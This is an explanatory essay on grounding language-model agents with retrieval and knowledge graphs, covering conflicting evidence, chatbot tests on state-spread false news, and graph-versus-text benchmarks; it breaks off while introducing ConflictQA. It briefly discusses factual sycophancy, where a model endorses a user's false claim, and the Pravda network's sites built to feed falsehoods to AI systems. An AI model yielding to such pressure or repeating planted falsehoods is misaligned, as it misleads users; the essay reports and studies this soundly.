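# Whether retrieval and knowledge graphs can ground language-model agents against contradictory evidence

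## How language-model agents use retrieved text and knowledge graphs

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Training leaves the model with facts it can state without looking anything up. Papers call these facts parametric knowledge; a plainer name is the model's memory. Grounding means giving the model outside evidence and having it base its answer on that evidence. The evidence may be text passages found by search or facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A designer can fix in advance when the search happens or leave that to the model. An agent is a model that decides what to search, what to read, and when to stop and answer. Its context is everything in its input when it answers: instructions, passages, tool results and the conversation so far.

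*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the text version its name, usually shortened to RAG. Language models of the time could not easily revise or expand what they had memorised, offered little insight into where their answers came from, and sometimes made things up. People can read and edit a collection of documents, so Lewis and colleagues attached one to a model. They built one index from Wikipedia in December 2016 and another from December 2018. Without retraining the model between runs, they tested it with each index on 82 leadership posts that had changed hands between those dates. With the matching index, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, those figures fell to 12% and 4%.

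Retrieval can supply facts newer than the model. It should also help with rare facts, since a model recalls a fact better the more often it appeared in training, as Fouilhé, Asher and Muller note in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). A reader can also open the retrieved passage and check it. But in the experiment with the two indexes, the answers followed the documents even when the documents were out of date. Lewis and colleagues warned that no outside source, including Wikipedia, is likely ever to be entirely factual.

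### From a document to an answer

For example, a user might ask an agent when the Harbour Museum, an invented museum, opened. The collection the agent will search contains a guidebook that gives the year as 1962 and a newspaper article that gives it as 1971.

Before it receives any questions, the system splits its documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Using a fixed length is fast and predictable, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that it can break a text in the middle of a thought. For example, the museum's name might end up in one passage and its opening year in the next. Some newer methods have a language model choose the boundaries instead.

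An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the question comes in, the system turns it into a vector and scores every passage by the inner product of the two vectors, which it calculates by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Many systems also run an older method that counts matching words. Word matching misses paraphrases but is often safer for proper names such as "Harbour Museum". A slower model may then re-rank the best candidates before the system passes on the top few.

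None of this ranking measures truth. In the original RAG design the arithmetic made that visible. Write x for the question, z for a passage and y for an answer. The system converted the scores into weights p(z|x), and the probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the top passages:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

Suppose the guidebook passage gets a weight of 0.6 and the newspaper passage 0.4, because the guidebook happens to be worded more like the question, and the generator copies whichever year it reads. Then 1962 has probability 0.6 and is chosen, even though the weights reflect similarity to the question rather than strength of evidence.

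Most current systems drop the weighted sum and instead paste the top passages into the prompt, one after another, with the question. Tang and colleagues call this the default, since it works with any model that can take a longer input. The prompt now contains both years, and the model writes its answer word by word, without a formula that sets how much each passage counts. The number of passages is limited by the context budget, which is the amount of text a model can take in and still use well at an acceptable cost. Past some point, extra passages can make answers worse.

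A model that retrieves text can still answer from what it learned in training. On one question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A correct answer accompanied by a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model used the passage. Tang and colleagues point out that a citation may just supply a source for something the model had already learned. They argue that crediting retrieval with an answer requires showing that the model fails without the evidence and that the evidence changed its answer.

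### The same question in a knowledge graph

Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, define a knowledge graph as a set of triples (h, r, t), in which a head entity h stands in relation r to a tail entity t. For example, a graph might contain the triples (Harbour Museum, opened in, 1971), (Harbour Museum, founded by, Ada Lind) and (Ada Lind, born in, Port Ellery).

People compile some knowledge graphs by hand. For others, a language model reads documents and writes the triples. When the documents disagree, as the guidebook and the newspaper do about the year, the conflict arises while the graph is being built, before anyone has asked a question. The program can store one year, the other, or both in contradictory triples. A bare triple doesn't include the source's author or date, which a reader would need to choose between them.

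If a user asks where the museum's founder was born, the system first has to find the entities in the question, a step called entity linking. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a simple method in which a language model picks out the names, the search service of the public graph Wikidata looks each one up, and the system takes the top result. If two towns have a Harbour Museum, the system may pick the wrong one and then retrieve accurate facts about it.

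From the linked entity the system follows edges. "Founded by" leads from the museum to Ada Lind, and "born in" leads from her to Port Ellery. Each step is a hop. The number of reachable entities grows quickly with every hop, so systems have to prune, and they do it in different ways:

- *KnowGPT* (2023) added entities lying on paths of up to two hops between the linked ones, and kept the 200 that scored as most relevant.
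- *Reranking Answers* starts from candidate answers that a language model has already produced, and takes the shortest paths between the question's entities and each candidate.
- Li and colleagues trained a small network to score each triple separately, using its wording and its distance in the graph from the entities in the question. The system keeps as many of the best triples as the model can handle.
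- *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) has the language model write a formal database query, which the graph database can then run.

All of this can take more work than a text search, but the last step is simple. Li and colleagues list the remaining triples in the prompt and instruct the model to answer from them. The graph data is then text again, and in a system that uses both kinds of source, a triple that gives 1971 can appear a few lines from a guidebook passage that gives 1962.

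### How an agent searches and stops

A fixed pipeline searches once, or as many times as its designer specified. An agent works in a loop, in which it writes a query, reads the results, and then either writes another query or answers. After reading the guidebook, it might search for "Harbour Museum opening ceremony" and find the newspaper article that the first query missed. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) write in *MILLSTONE* that such systems typically rank results by credibility and recency as well as relevance before writing an answer from sources that often conflict.

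*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) describes the search loop formally. After t searches, the agent has a list of queries and a collection of retrieved passages. It sees a bounded view of that collection, which may not include every passage, and uses it to decide whether to issue another query or finish. The loop also ends if the agent reaches its limit on searches or decision steps, or if a safeguard detects that it is repeating itself. An agent's stopping therefore does not indicate that the evidence is sufficient.

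*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) compared when agents stop with when they have enough support for an answer. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are small and long surpassed by newer models, and answered questions that need several facts in sequence. The smaller agent continued to its limit of eight rounds on 78 to 88% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The larger one nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51 to 79% of questions it did so before a separate checking model had found support for every fact the answer needed. When Roh and Han forced it to continue on 511 such questions from one benchmark, until the support was found or the rounds ran out, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 16% to 32%.

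Their remedy is to list the claims an answer needs, check each retrieved sentence against the list, and stop once every claim has a match. With clean lists taken from the benchmarks' annotations, this cut the smaller agent's rounds by 20 to 45% and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The rule is a sensible way to save effort, but it wouldn't help much with the museum. The checker keeps the best match found so far for each claim. If the claim is that the museum opened in 1962, the guidebook satisfies it and the agent stops, perhaps one search before it would have found the newspaper. Even finding the newspaper would not cancel the match.

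### Faithful answers and true ones

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied evidence, whether or not the evidence is true. If a museum opened in 1971 but the search returns only a guidebook that says 1962, a model that answers "1962" is faithful but wrong. A system that scores answers by their agreement with the sources will mark down a model that correctly answers "1971" from memory, because that answer is unfaithful.

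Whether a user wants the guidebook's date or the real one depends on the task. A summary of the guidebook should say 1962, but someone planning the museum's anniversary needs the real date. Sun, Bai and Dredze, in *Task Matters*, criticise earlier experiments because most used question answering over a passage, which assumes that the model should always rely on the passage.

When the context contains both passages, faithfulness is no longer a clear guide. The answer "1962" agrees with the guidebook but contradicts the newspaper. Only an answer that mentions both years agrees with everything supplied.

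### Three kinds of conflict

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sorted such disagreements into three kinds, and later papers have largely kept their scheme.

The supplied evidence can contradict the model's memory, as when the model learned in training that the museum opened in 1962 and the search returns only the newspaper. Xu and colleagues name two main causes of such conflicts. If the memory is out of date, the model should follow the passage, but if the passage is false, it should keep to its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example of outdated memory. Argentina were football's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match should rely on the news. A museum's opening year doesn't go out of date like this. It therefore helps to ask first whether the fact could have changed and, if it could not,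 to look harder at where the passage comes from. A blanket rule to trust the context, or to trust memory, gets one of these cases wrong, and Xu and colleagues reject both rules.

The passages can also contradict each other, and this is common. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google brought back conflicting evidence. The first thing to check is whether both passages might be true. The paper gives the example of George Washington, a name shared by the first American president and a jazz trombonist born in 1907. Similarly, there may be two Harbour Museums, or one that opened in borrowed rooms in 1962 and moved into its own building in 1971. If neither explanation holds, the dates and origins of the passages matter. The model's memory can provide further evidence, though it is weak evidence if the model learned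 from the same guidebook.

Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions. Developers call these notes memory, a word also used for what a model learned in training, so conflicts involving them are easy to misclassify. Because the notes reach the model as text in its context, *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a clash between an agent's notes and its written procedures as a conflict within the context that does not involve the model's training.

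Lastly, a model's memory can contradict itself. For example, it may give 1962 as the year a museum opened but 29 as the museum's age in 2000, which implies 1971. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to conflicting training data and counts only two notable earlier studies of it. Because memory has no passage to inspect or date to compare, the practical response is to detect the inconsistency and then search. Tang and colleagues describe a system called Rowen that submits the question in several wordings and languages, and even to different models, and searches when the answers disagree.

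### What the model can do, and what the user can do back

A model faced with both 1962 and 1971 can choose one year, report both with their sources, or search further, for instance for the museum's own records. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence does not settle the question.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argued that when a passage contradicts a model's memory, the model should notice the conflict, locate it, and give the distinct answers so that the user can decide. They tested GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on such passages. When asked, without worked examples, for one answer from the passage and one from its own knowledge, it got both right 3% of the time. Their best instructions raised that to 57%.

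However, reporting 1962 and 1971 as equally credible misleads the reader if the guidebook's 1962 is a known misprint. Choosing one date hides the dispute, which is fine only when the evidence strongly favors that date. Searching further takes time and uses up context, and may only turn up more copies of the same misprint. Abstaining avoids giving a wrong date but doesn't help a user whose question had a findable answer.

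Suppose the model has read both passages, found the museum's records and answered 1971. The user replies, "No, it was 1962." Challenging an answer already given, with or without a reason, is called pushback. The challenge becomes part of the context, like any passage, and the model may revise its answer in light of this new information, rightly or wrongly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) calls such a revision in-context updating. It can go wrong through factual sycophancy, in which the model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to believe it. Factual sycophancy can also occur without pushback, for example when a user opens with "I'm fairly sure it was 1962, but when did the museum open?"

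Shapira and colleagues distinguish a good revision from a sycophantic one by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. If the user adds that she is holding the programme of the opening ceremony, dated May 1962, the model has a reason to reconsider, even if the programme later proves to be a forgery. It has almost no reason to do so if she only repeats the year, even if she is right. The definition also requires an answer the model would have given otherwise. If the model had found only the guidebook and the newspaper, and had no reason to prefer either, it would have had no settled year to abandon, and it would be hard to say with any confidence that switching to 1962 at the user's word was sycophantic.

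## Chatbots with web search tested on false news stories

Web search helps most with short questions that have one settled answer. Without web access, OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking, a model from August 2025, answered 55% of the questions in the SimpleQA test correctly, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published scores. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 95.1% with search. There is little room for a higher score, since about 3% of the test's own answers are thought to be faulty.

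The gain from search is smaller on subjects the model already answers accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of GPT-5-thinking on three sets of questions that call for long factual answers. Error rates across the sets ranged from 1.1% to 3.7% with browsing off and from 0.7% to 1.0% with browsing on. Fan and colleagues point out that tests of this kind tend to use topics with plenty of online coverage, which leaves search little to correct. Real users' questions are less predictable, and in a sample of ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the same model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

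### Harder questions, with and without search

Fan and colleagues assembled 950 questions meant to be hard even with web search. They cover law, medicine, research papers and programming, and the relevant facts are often obscure. The model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. For the first three subjects, a judging system samples claims, fetches each cited source in full, and checks that the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement without support. For programming, one invented package or function fails the whole response.

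They ran GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 both ways. Newer models have since replaced both. The table gives the two tested models' hallucination rates in percent.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
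| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. It helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where the model can look up the answer in a particular document. In two cells, search raised the rate slightly, but chance could explain the difference.

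On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a wrong or non-existent reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's went beyond what the source supported. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper and wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to many papers being available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A reader who finds that the cited paper is real and relevant therefore still knows fairly little about whether the claim is right. The exact rates are also somewhat uncertain, because the judge agreed with human annotators on unsupported claims only 88% of the time.

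Google DeepMind's FACTS suite scores models separately on memory and search, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the gain from search, because the two parts use different questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 30.6% on memory and 73.2% on search. A typical memory question, quoted in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. One of the search questions asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years.

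The search score allows a rough before-and-after comparison for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question it could answer without searching, so its score without search is about zero by construction. With search, it answered 60.0% correctly, declined 21.5% and got 18.5% wrong. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right on 83.8% and wrong on about 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 was right less often, but it declined more questions and so was wrong slightly less often, about 10% of the time. Which of the two is the better assistant depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the same issue arises with the news.

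*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well five models from the Chinese Qwen3 family could spot and correct false claims when given web search results. All five improved on average, and the weaker models improved most, but a weak model with search could still do worse than a strong one without it. Search results are often incomplete or irrelevant, and weaker models have trouble filtering them.

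### When the page itself is wrong

In these tests, the correct answer is usually on the web, and the model has to find it and report it accurately. Sometimes the page it finds is wrong. In May 2024, shortly after Google began placing AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its US search results, one of them advised a user whose cheese was sliding off the pizza to mix some non-toxic glue into the sauce. The summary faithfully repeated a suggestion from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit.

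False news stories are a harder test than that joke, which nobody had planted to fool a search engine. Some governments spread false stories deliberately and on a large scale. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading question that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

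In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and got 180 answers. NPR names the products but not the models behind them, which change quickly. By the time the story appeared on August 30, OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026).

NPR then checked three things about each answer:

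- whether it opened with an accurate yes or no, or with a direct challenge to the false premise
- whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point
- whether it ended up at the correct conclusion

An answer that passed all three counted as a debunk, and one that failed all three counted as a complete fail. Anything in between was "muddled", which NPR also treated as a kind of failure.

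On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. ChatGPT also handled a doubtful source as a grounded system should. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and accounts linked to it.

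The failures varied. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it, but a pro-Russian network had circulated a video imitating the magazine's style. Meta AI did mention that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end. It seems right to count this as a failure, since many readers would have stopped well before then. But a more lenient grader would have passed some of the remaining quarter of answers.

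Every chatbot had web access, so the test can't isolate the effect of search. The stories were at most about seven months old, and without search many of the models would probably have known nothing about them. Poor sources still seem to make answers less accurate. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The sites may have misled it, or they may tend to cover stories that reputable outlets have not. In a working paper, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which fits either explanation.

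### AI summaries and ordinary search

NPR also tested the summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their search results. Overall, these debunked the stories more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots. Google's usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Bing produced a summary for under half the queries, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed queries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

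To compare the chatbots and summaries with ordinary search, NPR used roughly equivalent definitions of failure. NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if the answer did not challenge the false story in any way, and a page of search results only if all the relevant links repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the summaries failed more often.

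The chatbots did better than the search engines, even though a search engine passed if at least one of its ten links led to a sound article, which the reader still had to pick out. However, one of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian and may have lowered the search engines' scores on stories that Russia had spread. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came less from finding better pages than from relying less on the claims in similar pages.

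Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. The second point is partly fair, because a test made up entirely of propaganda can't measure how often a typical user gets a false answer. But the answer matters when someone has heard one of these stories and wants to check it, and the test can still show what happens then.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested eight AI search tools on a different task, identifying the articles that news excerpts came from. Researchers asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They had chosen excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results, which gave ordinary search a clear advantage. The tools seldom declined to answer and often guessed. ChatGPT Search answered all 200 of its queries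 and got 57% completely wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

### NewsGuard's audit of August 2025

NewsGuard had published a much worse result a year before the NPR test. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers to questions about the news, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. Chatbots used to reply that their training data ended too early or that the subject was too sensitive. Once they could search, they answered, but often relied on unreliable sites.

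In one case, Russia's Pravda network, about 150 sites that appear designed to feed falsehoods to AI systems, had spread a false story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared his people to a flock of sheep. The Decoder reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, including Claude, which had the best overall score.

However, the share of debunks must also have risen, from 51% to 65%, because every answer in this audit repeats the claim, debunks it or avoids the question. Refusals fell by 31 points, while falsehoods rose by 17 and debunks by 14. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. NewsGuard's monthly reports add the two together in a "fail rate", which on these figures fell from 49% to 35%. Falsehoods also rose as a share of the questions the chatbots did answer, from 26% to 35%, but the questions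 they used to decline may well have been the hardest.

Web search also probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The AI search company Perplexity has searched the web since its launch, so adding search can't be why its tool went from debunking every claim in August 2024 to repeating 47% of them a year later. Euronews (2025) noted that NewsGuard offered no explanation beyond user complaints about the tool's quality.

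The monthly editions between the two Augusts make comparing those two months look even less reliable. The table adds figures for December 2024 (Sadeghi, 2025, *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*), June 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025) and July 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*). All figures are percentages of answers, and the debunk figures for the two Augusts are 100 minus the sum of the other columns.

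| Edition | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| December 2024 | 40 | 22 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

Chatbots repeated more falsehoods in December 2024 than in August 2025, even though they still avoided more than a fifth of the questions in December. Between July and August 2025, falsehoods rose by 15 points while refusals fell by only 5. Each edition uses a new set of claims, and some sets are evidently harder than others. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes that month's high rate to a surge of breaking news, including the outbreak of the Israel-Iran war.

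### Why the two tests do not make a trend

Chatbots may have improved between August 2025 and July 2026, but comparing the earlier figure of 35% with NPR's later figure of roughly 25% can't establish that, because nearly everything else changed too.

NewsGuard's audits use three kinds of prompt. Two resemble NPR's neutral and leading questions. The third, which has no equivalent in NPR's test, imitates someone trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards to produce propaganda. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the audits cover politics, health, international affairs and companies, whereas NPR used only stories that foreign states had pushed.

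Timing probably matters even more. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the company tests claims in the month they are spreading, and repeating a test later often gives different results because by then chatbots are citing new reporting and fact-checks. Some of NPR's stories had been around for more than six months, so a search in July 2026 could find corrections that did not exist when the stories were new.

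The two tests also covered different chatbots. The two worst scores in the 2025 audit went to the products of Inflection, a smaller American company (57%), and Perplexity (47%), and NPR tested neither. The Decoder gives 2025 scores for five of NPR's six chatbots, all except Grok, and they average 29%. Leaving out the products that NPR did not test therefore removes more than half of the apparent ten-point improvement.

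The difference in scoring has the opposite effect. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, including some that repeated a falsehood and then qualified it, while the 35% covers only answers that repeated false claims. An answer that NPR failed because its caveat came late might have been in a different category in 2025.

NewsGuard's results also call for caution because it sells reliability ratings, so it benefits when people believe that chatbots can't tell good sources from bad. That doesn't make its counts wrong, and it publishes months with good results as well as bad ones. But in the 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose the claims, wrote the prompts and graded the answers. In the later test, NPR graded the answers, which is an improvement, but it used NewsGuard's fact-checks and NewsGuard had picked the narratives.

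NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), from three months before the 35% result, is a closer match to the NPR test because it also tested foreign propaganda, using claims from the Pravda network. Chatbots failed to counter the claims 24% of the time, almost exactly NPR's figure for the following year. The prompts and products still differ, so the similar figures don't prove that nothing changed. My best guess is that chatbots with search fail on roughly a quarter of such questions, and that a swing of ten points either way reflects the month's stories more than the technology.

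## Knowledge graphs compared with text retrieval, and what happens when the two disagree

The chatbots in these news tests searched for text. A knowledge graph instead holds facts that a person or a program has already picked out of documents and linked together. In published comparisons, this helps mainly when an answer depends on connecting facts from different places. Text search does about as well when the answer is in one passage, and it usually costs less.

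### Where graphs win and lose

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, compared seven graph-based systems with ordinary text retrieval on two collections. One was a set of medical guidelines. The other was novels from before the twentieth century, which models were less likely to have memorised. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the answers. The questions had four levels of difficulty:

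- fact retrieval, such as which region of France Mont St. Michel is in
- complex reasoning, which links facts from several places, such as how one character's agreement with another relates to the way people saw England's rulers
- summarising, such as what part a Cornish boatman plays for visitors exploring the area
- creative writing, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article

The table gives scores out of 100 for how well the answers matched a reference answer in meaning and facts. HippoRAG2, the strongest graph system on most of these tasks, matches triples to the question and uses the links between them to rank passages. Microsoft's GraphRAG, an early system, groups related entities into communities and has a language model summarise each one.

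| Task | Novels, text | Novels, HippoRAG2 | Novels, Microsoft | Medical, text | Medical, HippoRAG2 | Medical, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Summarising | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

On the novels, HippoRAG2 roughly tied with text retrieval on fact questions and led by 10 to 13 points on everything else. On the medical guidelines, it led by only about 3 points on reasoning and did worse than text retrieval on summaries. That is a little surprising, because Xiang and colleagues chose the guidelines for their tight organisation, which ought to suit a graph. Microsoft's graph system did worse than text retrieval on every medical task, so graph systems differ too much to recommend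 or reject as a group.

The retrieval figures help explain the pattern. For fact questions about the novels, text search found 83% of the evidence needed for an answer, and HippoRAG, the predecessor of HippoRAG2, found 80%. For reasoning questions, text search found only 64%, while HippoRAG found 88%. A single fact usually sits in one passage, whose wording resembles the question. A reasoning question may also need a passage that shares hardly any words with it, which HippoRAG can reach by following edges in the graph.

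Yet HippoRAG scored 38.5 on the same reasoning questions, lower than plain text retrieval. HippoRAG2 found less of the evidence (70%), but what it returned was much more relevant, and it scored 53.4. Finding the evidence seems to help only if the system doesn't return too much irrelevant text with it.

### How much of the gain survives a fairer test

Many of the larger gains reported for graph methods come from evaluations in which a language model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested this kind of judge by having it compare two runs of the same system. They used LightRAG, a popular graph system that looks up the entities and relations in a question and adds their immediate neighbours. The two runs should roughly tie, but with GPT-4o-mini as judge, one won 90% of the comparisons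 because its answers were longer and came first in the prompt. In answers of about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), an extra 25 tokens could produce a gap of more than 50 points.

Zeng and colleagues then showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, made the answers similar in length, allowed ties and ran the comparison 25 times. They also replaced the questions, which earlier studies had generated from vague summaries of the documents. For a Harry Potter novel, that method had produced a question about predicting box office success.

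LightRAG's developers reported that it won 66.7% of comparisons with plain text retrieval on a collection of agriculture textbooks. In Zeng and colleagues' new test it won 39.1%, and plain text retrieval did slightly better than LightRAG across all the collections. The best graph system, FastGraphRAG, still beat plain text retrieval, but by less than 8 points. Zeng and colleagues generated their questions from a knowledge graph, so any resulting bias should have favoured the graph systems. They also found that the advantage of graphs generally grew with the size of the collection.

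*GraphRAG-Bench* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoided such contests for most of its 1,018 university computer science questions, which had set answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.7% without retrieval, 71.7% with simple word matching and 73.6% with RAPTOR, the best of nine graph methods. RAPTOR builds a tree of summaries and contains no triples. Two of the others, DALK and G-Retriever, did worse than no retrieval, and all nine lowered accuracy in mathematics, where reading an explanation is a poor substitute for working through the steps.

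The graph methods did improve the written reasoning, which a language model graded against experts' explanations. The score rose from 55.5 without retrieval to 60.9 with the best graph method. But retrieval by word matching scored 59.2, so most of the gain came from having evidence in the prompt, whatever its form.

### When a graph saves tokens and when it spends them

Knowledge graphs can take up more of the context than text retrieval, even though a triple is shorter than a passage. Xiang and colleagues found that prompts in the global mode of Microsoft's GraphRAG, which answers from community summaries spanning the whole collection, grew from about 7,800 tokens on the easiest tasks to 40,000 on the hardest. LightRAG's prompts were about 10,000 tokens long and HippoRAG2's about 1,000, which is close to the length of prompts in plain text retrieval.

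In the same study, the global mode used an average of about 331,000 tokens per question on the novels, compared with 879 for plain text retrieval. The larger figure probably includes every model call made to produce an answer, not just the final prompt. Zeng and colleagues measured a similar 326,200 tokens for Microsoft's system on a different collection, and attributed it to repeated calls to sort through the summaries.

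In a September 2026 study, retrieving from a knowledge graph instead of text substantially reduced the number of tokens the model had to read. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, used a language model to extract triples from 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles on Latin American culture. They then tested Qwen2.5-3B on multiple-choice questions, choosing this very small model because it hadn't already learned most of the answers. It scored 60.2% without evidence and 93.4% with text passages, which averaged 2,814 tokens per question. It scored 89.7% with G-Retriever, the graph method that had done badly on the textbooks, and read an average of only 875 tokens.

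So the context shrank by more than two-thirds, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points. Each question drew on a single article, which favours text, and graphs might do as well as text on questions that need several. But the questions were multiple choice, so a triple could help by ruling out wrong options without containing the answer. Poulenard and colleagues therefore think their comparison understates what is lost in turning text into triples. When they gave the extractor hints from the test questions, which a real system couldn't see in advance, accuracy rose to 91.4%. This suggests that ordinary extraction had left out facts the questions needed.

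Extracting the graph also cost 72.26 euros in model fees before the first question. At an illustrative price of one euro per million input tokens, the 1,939 tokens saved on each question are worth about 0.2 cents, so the graph would recover that cost after about 37,000 questions. At a lower token price, it would take more questions.

Poulenard and colleagues also trained a component that turns the selected triples into a vector and feeds it to the model along with the text of the triples. Each training run took nearly three hours. Without the vector, the score with the same triples was only 73.1%. Developers who can use a model only through a company's interface usually can't add a vector like this. That may be why G-Retriever did so poorly in the textbook test, which used GPT-4o-mini.

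The token count depends mostly on whether the triples replace text in the prompt or are added to it. G-Retriever sends a small selection of triples and no passages. LightRAG sends entities, their neighbours and the source passages, and Microsoft's system also sends summaries that a model wrote about whole communities. Harder questions involve more entities, so they produce longer prompts in systems that expand outwards from those entities. Longer prompts cost more money and can also lower accuracy.

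The number of tokens needed for construction varies in much the same way. For 20 textbooks containing 7 million words, Xiao and colleagues measured about 10 million tokens to build RAPTOR's tree, 33 million for standard knowledge graphs, and 80 to 84 million for Microsoft's GraphRAG and LightRAG, which also generate descriptions of entities and relations. A hospital that asks thousands of questions about stable guidelines would use few construction tokens per question. For a news agent whose documents change every hour, plain text search is probably the better choice.

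### ConflictQA: a triple against a passage

Many systems now use both knowledge graphs and retrieved text, which can disagree, as when a triple gives 1971 and a passage gives 1962. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictQA, a test of what happens in such cases.

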